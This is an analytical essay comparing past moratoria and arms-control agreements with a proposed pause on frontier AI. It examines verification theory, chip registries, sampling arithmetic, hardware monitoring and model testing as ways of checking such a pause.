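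His breach strengthened the norm. In March 2019, 18 scientists, including Berg and Eric Lander, called for governments to suspend pregnancies from edited embryos for about five years. Other leading researchers preferred strict regulation without a fixed term. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited implanting edited embryos, and China made it a crime in 2021. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies asked for a ten-year moratorium. The norm may now face financial pressure that it did not face in 2015. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced later in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether editing embryos could be made safe.

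### A warning before anyone can build it

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things normally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not attack it.

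In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating a mirror cell. They included Craig Venter, who had founded Celera, and some who had abandoned the goal of making one. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers around the world have taken up the subject. Mirror life might become possible in ten to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), so there is time to prepare a rule.

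The pause on creating mirror life started under better conditions than most, since nobody has a product to protect and almost nobody defends building the organism. Yet Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is harder than this agreement suggests. Mirror molecules could make useful medicines, but the same research brings a mirror cell closer. Scientists disagree about where to stop, for example whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins. According to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, some want to ban the research or restrict it heavily. Stopping early would block some harmless work, but if only the finished organism were banned, legal research could come within one step of disaster.

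### Anti-satellite missile tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to take shelter. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of this kind, and about three dozen other countries have done the same. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on all states to make the same commitment.

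Only the United States, China, India and Russia have destroyed a satellite this way, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, objecting that it left countries free to develop and keep the weapons. The United States certainly gave up little by making the pledge, because it had shown in 2008 that its missiles could hit a satellite, and it can still practise by aiming at an empty point in space.

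No country has openly carried out a destructive anti-satellite test since Russia's in 2021. Compliance is easy to check because good radar can detect the debris. The pledges not to test may have helped, but Russia also had reason to stop after endangering its own cosmonauts, and debris threatens all satellites, including the testing country's own.

### Why some pauses became rules

Several of these pauses were easier to accept because they had a narrow target, but that can't explain why the 1958 halt in nuclear testing lasted less than three years while the later one has lasted about 30. Both covered every nuclear explosion. Having few participants isn't enough to make a pause last either, since the 1958 halt had only three. It matters more whether the participants include everyone who is able and wants to do what the pause forbids. The main weakness of the anti-satellite pledges is that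 some of the countries in that position haven't made them.

The record better fits the idea that pauses hold when the parties lose little by waiting. In 1961 Soviet scientists had new bombs to try and their leaders believed the country was behind. By 1996 the nuclear powers had weapons that worked and ways to maintain them without testing. A pause is also less impressive when the parties lose little by it, since they might have stopped anyway. Asilomar delayed a few experiments that scientists wanted to do, while the anti-satellite pledges may not have delayed any tests.

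It also helps a moratorium to have something ready to replace it, even if that is not a finished treaty. Berg's group arranged a meeting and asked for guidelines before anyone grew impatient. The negotiators of 1958 had only the hope of an agreement, and each month without one strengthened the officials who wanted to test. The CTBT has never taken effect, but its signatories built its monitoring stations, which have given governments a common set of facts to debate.

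The response to a breach depended on what the violator gained. He Jiankui gained nothing that other scientists needed to match, so they could condemn him and tighten the rules. American and Russian leaders could likewise ignore North Korea's tests, which did not threaten their lead in weapons design. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Kennedy's advisers feared falling behind, and he ordered American tests within a week. Close competitors, including AI companies, are therefore likely to find a pause harder to keep than scientists who mostly risk making a discovery second. For the same reason, American leaders may abandon the moratorium if the accusations against China convince them that secret tests are improving its weapons, even though nobody has proved that a test took place.

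## What made agreement possible, and is it present for AI?

Rivals in the nuclear, space and genome races reached some agreements and failed to reach others. Two theories from political science attribute much of the difference to how much each side must see of the other's work and how much of its own it can safely show.

### The danger of letting inspectors in

An arms race is expensive for both sides, so they should usually be able to find limits that leave both better off. They rarely do, and the common explanation is fear of secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds this explanation incomplete, because a government can prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. The paper argues that the main obstacle is what else the inspectors would learn. Monitoring has to be close enough to make cheating unprofitable without helping the other side attack or outbuild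 the state that accepts it.

In their model, one state may secretly arm while a rival watches with its own spies and satellites. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the two can sustain an agreement without inspectors only if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding a race or a war, G is what the cheat gains from its new weapons, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the benefit a cheat can expect to lose because the rival detects the attempt or the new weapons reveal it. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

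Fast progress makes this condition much harder to meet. Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the rival needs to detect a third of the failures, but if the chance is 20%, it needs to detect 88%.

Inspectors make detection more likely, but they can endanger the government that admits them. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq during the 1990s, although he had no weapons programme left to protect, according to Coe and Vaynman. The office that had concealed his earlier programmes also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

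Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. Those limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, or the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of its navy ministry put it.

The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspectors' access. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so inspection seemed less dangerous to the country.

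A neutral inspectorate could reduce the danger by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq is a reason for doubt. Better sensors also help by reducing the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements with each other more easily, since outsiders can already see much of what they do, but that is little help between the United States and China.

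### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how two features of a technology affect this trade-off. Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration means they learn more about other things while they look.

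States can limit a technology that has only one of two problems: its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), or it has many uses (high integration). Reactors and enrichment plants can serve a power station or a bomb, but they have few other uses, so inspectors who examine them closely learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Warships and aircraft have many uses but are easy to recognise, and states have limited them with restricted inspections or none. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone".

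A technology can move into or out of the dead zone. In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons. By then satellites had many civilian and military uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban and inspections would expose sensitive information. Talks later in the decade also failed.

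Missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart from space rockets. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and SALT I limited them without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the change in the missiles. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, engineers could sometimes make a technology easier to regulate by building its permitted and forbidden versions differently.

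Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines it as one of five security arrangements that might hold lessons for AI. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its scale from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a verification plan, objecting that it would expose companies' secrets and that a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites. The problem with the dead zone is that an inspection plan can expose secrets and still miss cheating.

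Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems look alike from outside and countries will use AI almost everywhere. There is already some evidence for this. Goldstein cites a June 2026 report that Anthropic, which sells its models to the public, had placed about half a dozen engineers at the US National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking.

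But their forecast goes beyond their evidence. They tested the theory on 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform, and left out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors and, arguably, AI. Only five of their 29 cases were in the dead zone.

A pause on frontier AI would also avoid the need to separate military from civilian work, because it would stop both. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar interwar option. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but it would have deprived the economy of cars and lorries. A broad AI pause would likewise be easier to check than a military one, but countries would have to give up more.

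Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build. Other governments can often see the effects of an attack without inspecting the software behind it. But they can respond only after the damage is done, so such limits are little use against an irreversible accident.

Some analysts think both theories overstate the importance of information. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it, so no inspection system can produce a meaningful agreement. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) presents Cold War arms control as partly a way for the superpowers to protect their joint dominance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) adds that governments also negotiate to gain an advantage, and that the ABM Treaty served several purposes at once. The INF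 Treaty counts against Trachtenberg's strongest claim, although it required a change in Soviet policy. If Cameron is right, Washington and Beijing might agree more readily to keep powerful AI from others than to limit their own.

### Thirteen cases and six conditions

The table compares the main agreements and failed negotiations of the three races, with a pause on frontier AI in the last row. "Checkable" means the parties could check compliance by methods they would accept. "Low cost" means they gave up little that they badly wanted.

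| Agreement | Outcome | Few capable actors | Parity or mutual vulnerability | Shared view of danger | Checkable | Low cost | Recent shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Never agreed | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Test halt, 1958** | Collapsed in 1961 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| **Limited Test Ban, 1963** | Kept | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
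| **NPT, 1968** | Mostly kept | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **SALT I, 1972** | Mostly kept, but warheads multiplied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **INF, 1987** | Missiles destroyed; ended in 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **START, 1991** | Cuts made | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Outer Space Treaty, 1967** | No known breach of the weapons ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
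| **Anti-satellite talks, 1978–89** | Never agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| **Moon Agreement, 1979** | Space powers stayed out | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Bermuda Principles, 1996** | Mostly kept | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| **Celera merger talks, 1999** | Failed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Genome truce, 2000** | Partly kept | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
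| **Pause on frontier AI** | Proposed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Disputed | No | Partly |

The successes differ most clearly from the failures in two conditions, that compliance could be checked and that governments had to give up little. Every agreement that worked met both conditions at least partly, and each of the five failures lacked one or the other. These are rough judgements made in hindsight, when it is easy to call a sacrifice small because a government accepted it.

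A shock was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. The Baruch Plan failed even though it came less than a year after Hiroshima, while SALT I succeeded without a recent disaster. Every successful treaty between governments had, at least in part, both parity and a shared view of the danger. The genome scientists reached agreement without a common danger, and the Bermuda Principles relied on two funders being much stronger than everyone else. Almost every case had few capable actors, so the table gives little idea of what happens when there are many.

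### How frontier AI differs from the earlier races

| | Nuclear | Space | Genome | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | Governments | Governments | Public funders and one company | Companies |
| **Main things to control** | Uranium and plutonium | Rockets and satellites | Data | Chips, software and weights |
| **Ease of copying the result** | Low | Low | High, by design | High once weights are public |
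| **Other uses** | Few | Few at first, many by the 1980s | Research and medicine | Most of the economy |
| **Time between major advances** | Years | Months to years | Years | Months |
| **Finish line** | None | A Moon landing | A complete sequence | None agreed |

**Actors.** Private companies lead AI development, which makes an agreement between governments harder to carry out. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) points out that governments tightly control nuclear weapons but have much less control over AI companies, and that the US government fears losing its lead if it regulates them too strictly. The government can still act quickly when it wants to. In June 2026, Goldstein reports, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The chip industry is also far more concentrated than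 AI development. Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing.

**Parity.** The American lead is short, but the United States also has more compute, so China could reasonably fear that a pause would preserve its disadvantage. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means. Hatz also reviews a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for a substitute for nuclear deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence. This threat depends on detection as much as a treaty does, because a state would have to discover a rival's project in time to sabotage it.

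Experts could describe a nuclear war in detail, but Vermeer argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) that scenarios of AI catastrophe are still too vague to guide policy in the same way. He concludes that a moratorium is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risk, and notes that developers, including many who had signed the 2023 call for a moratorium, ignored it. McNamara writes that some experts see little hard evidence of any threat to human survival.

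On the other side, Wasil and colleagues point to a 2023 declaration in which more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of misuse and of AI that does not do what its makers intend. Xi's remarks at the Washington summit were consistent with that declaration. Goldstein thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely tactical, and in any case these statements do not commit anyone to giving anything up. The shared fear of nuclear weapons also took time to develop, since Stalin did not seem worried about an arms race in 1946.

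**Checking.** Software is easy to hide and copy. In the June 2026 report that Goldstein discusses, Anthropic warned that developers can hide model training far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Those who think checking is possible reply that training still needs many chips, which are physical objects made by a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, support controls on chips but concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

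Published weights are a bigger problem for keeping AI from spreading than for a pause. A pause would stop the training of more capable models without requiring governments to recall existing ones. But developers could keep improving a published model with modest computing power, so the strongest open models would limit what a pause could achieve.

AI compares worst with the earlier agreements in how much the parties would have to give up. In 2026 Anthropic said that AI wrote 80% of its code and that the length of task its models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. If the doubling continued, a one-year pause would forgo an eightfold increase in that length. Businesses could keep using today's models during a pause, so they would lose less than under a ban on AI. But a pause would delay growth that investors have paid for and military benefits that governments expect.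 Supporters of a pause can cite the same trend as evidence that there is little time to make the next models safe. Whether a pause gives up too much therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, as it did in the worked example of two racing developers.

**Shock.** Nothing in AI has had the effect of Hiroshima, but events in 2026 changed the debate. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that could find more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities, from general release, and in June it called for a way to verify a slowdown. Goldstein observes that researchers treated self-improving AI as hypothetical a few years ago, and that many now see it as much closer. Vermeer thinks a moratorium might have better prospects after an incident that made catastrophic risk obvious to the public.

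Alarm can also make governments more secretive. In 1946, the same year American diplomats proposed international control of atomic energy, Congress banned the exchange of information with other countries on its industrial uses. Eighty years later, Washington responded to Anthropic's new models by keeping foreigners from using them. A serious AI accident might produce a treaty, but it might equally convince each government that it must control the technology before its rivals do.

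### What comparative studies recommend

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and his answer depends on what kind of AI a government wants to control. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical things that inspectors can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear system could suit it. If the risks are small, governments could leave most of the rules to developers, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers shared professional norms like those of geneticists.

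He treats encryption as a warning. For years the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software. Determined users abroad got it anyway, American companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. If dangerous AI can run on ordinary computers, controls on it could do similar harm.

Frontier AI does not stay in one of Vermeer's categories for long. A new model may need a huge data centre to train, but within months a rival may publish one about as good that took much less compute to train. Nuclear-style controls might therefore suit the newest models, but the same abilities would soon need a different kind of rule.

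Wasil and colleagues conclude from their five cases that inspection is essential and that agreements must adapt as technology changes. Their cases also show that inspectors can do little alone. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The treaty's inspectorate exposed this, but Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, makes every decision by consensus, and Russia has used this to block updates to the control lists. An AI agreement with the same rule could soon be out of date.

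Hatz is less concerned with finding a model to copy, and some of the 43 works she reviews use nuclear history as a source of warnings or ideas instead. Toby Ord, for instance, cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving safety research until just before a laboratory builds very powerful AI, because secrets would leak and rivals would be too close behind to leave enough time. Other writers have adapted old proposals. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", for example, states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that refused to take part.

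"Chips for Peace" borrows from nuclear history, but for AI it depends on governments being able to keep track of chips. Hatz notes that researchers have moved from comparing AI with the 1940s to comparing it with later treaties and inspections. She suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the best comparison goes out of date before researchers finish studying it.

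## Could anyone check that limits on AI are being kept?

A government checking a limit on frontier AI would need to know where the advanced chips are, what their owners use them for and what the resulting models can do. Most proposals start with the chips, because software and data take up little space and electricity has many other uses.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Companies would declare their large groups of chips and the work they ran on them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody had a large group of undeclared chips. A cheat would look for the easiest check to evade, so a system could do three of them perfectly and still fail, as nuclear safeguards did in Iraq.

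Inspectors checking a pause, or a cap on the size of training runs, mainly need to track the chips. If an agreement allowed new models that passed a safety test, inspectors would also have to test the models, which is harder to do convincingly.

### How many chips could go missing?

A chip in the class of Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so each might average 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 16 chips about five years (160 million seconds) and 10,000 chips about three days (250,000 seconds).

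Inspectors could therefore safely ignore a couple of missing servers, but a missing warehouse of chips would matter within a week. How many missing chips matter depends on the cap and on how long the cheating can stay hidden. The table shows how many H100-class chips it would take to reach each cap in a given time. The middle row is the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

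| Cap on one training run | Chips needed in a month | In three months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | 950 | 320 | 80 |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 9,500 | 3,200 | 790 |
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | 95,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |

The IAEA's equivalent is the significant quantity, such as 8 kg of separated plutonium, and it aims to detect the loss of that much within a month. With the same one-month goal and a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the significant quantity of chips would be about 9,500, which would cost around $285 million at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 9,500 would be roughly half a percent of that year's H100 shipments.

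Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while some plutonium gets stuck inside the pipes of the plants that process it. But the number of chips needed for a serious violation falls each time a faster chip comes out, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1945 because it depends mostly on physics.

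Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips rather than every one. If M of the N chips on a register are missing, a serial number picked at random has a 1 − M/N chance of leading to a chip that is where it should be. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check about log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − M/N) chips, a version of a formula that Baker used in 2023. If 10,000 of 2 million chips are missing, they need about 460 checks. If the cap is so low that 80 missing chips matter, they need about 58,000. By comparison, the IAEA verified about 25,000 seals in a year.

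### Keeping track of the chips

These spot checks cannot reveal unregistered chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Goldstein goes further and thinks a pause cannot be enforced without physical checks on the chip supply chain.

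A chip registry would record each advanced chip's owner and location until somebody destroyed it. Baker describes how inspectors could check the registry with methods borrowed from nuclear treaties. At the factory, instruments would count the machines' output, and inspectors would compare the total with purchases of materials. Inspectors would also watch the gates, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. At data centres, they would pick serial numbers and ask to see the matching chips. Cameras would run between visits, and inspectors would be present when owners scrapped old chips.

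Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants made the more advanced kinds of chip in 2023, which makes a registry practical for new chips. The millions already sold would be harder to track. Inspectors could count the chips that owners declared, but they would have to trace the rest through sales records, and traders have already moved some through third countries to get around American export controls. The registry would also have to cover China's factories. Export controls give China a reason to build more of them, so the supply chain may become harder to monitor.

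Chips could also help to verify their location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. Researchers cited by Ansari think a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. The method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

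Satellites and electricity records might reveal some undeclared data centres, since thousands of chips use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. But a power meter alone cannot show whether the chips are training AI or forecasting the weather.

### Checking what the chips do

During a pause, data centres would presumably keep serving customers with existing models, and inspectors would have to establish that none of the work was forbidden training.

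One way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model is to re-run samples of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. They couldn't require an exact match, because repeating the same training can give slightly different results. A developer might invent a plausible record of training that never took place. Researchers have proposed further tests to detect this, but nobody has shown that they would catch a government determined to cheat.

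The inspectors would need a place to do this where they couldn't steal the model. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and protect the chips so it could trust the results. The other side would control what left the building, letting out little more than a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted equipment "a tall order".

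Once inspectors had confirmed the declared work, they would add up the chip-hours it needed and compare them with the hours available. A data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so even if inspectors can account for 99% of it, the remaining 1% is enough for a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants.

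Two kinds of device could help inspectors check what AI chips are being used for. Power sensors attached to the chips could show whether they were drawing more electricity than the declared work required. Network taps could read a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors would compare with what the declared work should produce. Both could be fitted to existing equipment, although the best network taps would need redesigned networking hardware. Putting a power sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of them. It would be cheaper to use one per server rack, but the margin of error would be larger.

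Simpler measurements can already distinguish AI training from other computing work if nobody disguises the work. According to Ansari, software using signals such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Researchers have not systematically tested it on disguised work.

Another option is to make forbidden training inefficient, so that inspectors have less to interpret. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside. The group could answer users' questions, which requires sending only small amounts of text, but it would be poorly suited to sharing a large training run with other groups. This would make permitted and forbidden uses easier to tell apart, as silos once did for missiles and space rockets. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment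 would probably be enough. Ansari is more doubtful, because new training methods need far less communication between chips.

### Features built into the chips

The most precise records would come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read. Nvidia's H100 has versions of both features.

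Nvidia designed these features mainly to protect cloud customers from one another and from the companies that rent out the chips. Under an arms agreement, the features would have to withstand attacks by a government with the chip in its own laboratory. The record of such features is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security rating. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip's hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

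Ansari argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find, as it does on an IAEA seal. A national laboratory could probably open and alter one chip, but altering thousands would be very slow. The greater danger is a weakness added during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it. American and Chinese inspectors would each worry about this in the other country's chips.

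Ansari also reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, such as meters that count FLOP. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. On that schedule, a programme that began today would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Installing a secure processor beside existing chips might take less time. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

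### Staff and spies

Inspectors could immediately start talking to the people who work on AI, without waiting for chips to be upgraded. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Anyone who wanted to hide a large project would need many such workers to keep quiet.

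An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, show them what their employer had declared, and reward those who reported a false declaration. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. A government might respond by limiting the secret work to a small group it trusted and watched closely. No one can predict how often whistleblowers would come forward, particularly in countries where they could expect prison.

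Foreign intelligence would probably matter more. Baker looked at four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites, and the agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began investigating mainly because intelligence services had tipped it off. In Iraq, it was using special powers that the Security Council had given it after a war. An AI inspectorate would likely depend on the same few intelligence services, whoever employed its staff.

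Automation could weaken all of these methods. If AI systems do most of the programming and research, a secret project needs fewer people, so there are fewer who might talk. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require the AI systems doing this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have to remove that behaviour, so at least one person would still know about the cheating.

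### Testing the models

To test what a model can do, inspectors would have to be sure that it was the one its developer actually used, and the developer would have to be sure that the inspectors could not copy it. Confidential computing could help with both. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

The tests themselves are less reliable. When inspectors pointed a neutron detector at a Soviet missile, experts on both sides could agree on what the reading meant. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement that can reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are studying models' internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that most experts would accept as conclusive. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but testers who find none may just not have known how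 to bring it out.

### What is ready?

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods for monitoring AI or enforcing limits on it and put them in four groups: usable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), needing research, and speculative. The table shows the methods most relevant to an agreement between governments.

| Method | What it would reveal or do | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
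| **Visits to data centres** | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now |
| **Electricity monitoring** | Large computing sites, but not their purpose | Usable now |
| **Cloud companies' records** | Who rented chips and for how long | Usable now |
| **Classifying work from power and network data** | Whether chips are training a model | Usable with cooperative companies; near-term against cheats |
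| **Chip registry** | Who has each chip | Near-term |
| **Location checks by timed signals** | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| **Re-running samples of training** | Whether a declared run took place | Needs research |
| **Secure logs for large training runs** | Which programs and data the chips used | Needs research |
| **FLOP meters on chips** | How much work each chip has done | Needs research |
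| **Training runs that start only with several governments' keys** | Would block unapproved runs | Speculative |

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying are outside this classification because they are not hardware. All three have long histories in other fields.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods are years from use, but they point out that access can often replace technology. Checking a data centre remotely requires specially designed chips, but foreign inspectors who are allowed inside can start by counting the chips there. Scher and Thiergart think checks on many kinds of agreement could be feasible even at short notice, given enough political will. Much of the delay could therefore be political, as it was before the INF Treaty.

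An agreement to switch off the largest groups of chips would be the simplest to check. Without seeing any code, inspectors could confirm that a data centre was drawing almost no power. The INF Treaty similarly set a limit of zero on the missiles it covered. But a shutdown would also deprive businesses of the models they already use, and governments would be far less likely to accept it.

### Is AI harder to check than missiles?

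Baker made a hopeful case for verifying limits on AI in 2023, in research done mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He listed the objections governments had raised to nuclear inspection and asked whether preparation could make the AI version of each no harder to deal with than problems some nuclear agreement had overcome.

The most obvious objection to inspections is that companies would fear inspectors might steal their models. Baker argues that if inspectors could check chips without seeing the data on them, having them in the building would be no worse than what states have already accepted. The superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, and governments have let the IAEA put cameras near secret centrifuge designs.

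Baker also expects the costs to be tolerable. The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. When he wrote, estimates put the number of large data centres at between 100 and 1,000, and only some had the most advanced AI chips. He calculated that, even on pessimistic assumptions, interruptions to data centres would cost 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear plants.

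To overcome the lack of legal precedent, Baker recommends starting with a limited system that can expand. The IAEA, for example, began with research reactors and later added other plants. Its improvements spread faster when it could adopt them by majority vote than when each country's legislature had to ratify them.

This argument's weak point is the condition "with preparation". The first preparation on Baker's list is to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, which is most of the technical problem. In their 2025 report, he and his colleagues still treat much of it as unsolved. Even if each difficulty has a nuclear precedent, governments might not accept all of them together. Baker concedes that states are probably less willing to put up with burdensome inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons, although he thinks this could change as the dangers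 become more pressing.

Anthropic, however, warned in June 2026 that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, noting that training uses general-purpose inputs. It also said that even detecting violations, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies.

A secret training run is better compared to a secret enrichment plant than to a missile silo. Anthropic is right about silos, but they were among the easiest things for nuclear treaties to check, because they stay in one place for decades, have one purpose and are visible from space. Training runs and enrichment plants both need specialised equipment, a building, a good deal of power and skilled staff. Inspectors have a poor record of finding secret enrichment plants by themselves, although intelligence services have often found them before they produced enough material for a bomb.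 Large training runs may be about as hard to find.

Limits on AI are also harder to check because inspectors have less time to act. A country that diverts plutonium still has to make a weapon, and inspectors who find the material in time can lock it up again. A finished model can be used and copied at once. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips would finish long before a monthly inspection. Inspectors would have to notice the missing chips before anyone used them, because discovering the training afterwards might be too late.

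Developers can also spread training over many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. Distributed training makes satellites less useful and could undermine limits on connections between chips. It weakens a chip registry much less, because a divided training run still needs about as many chips in total. This is a good reason to put the registry first, even though it is less developed than satellite photography.

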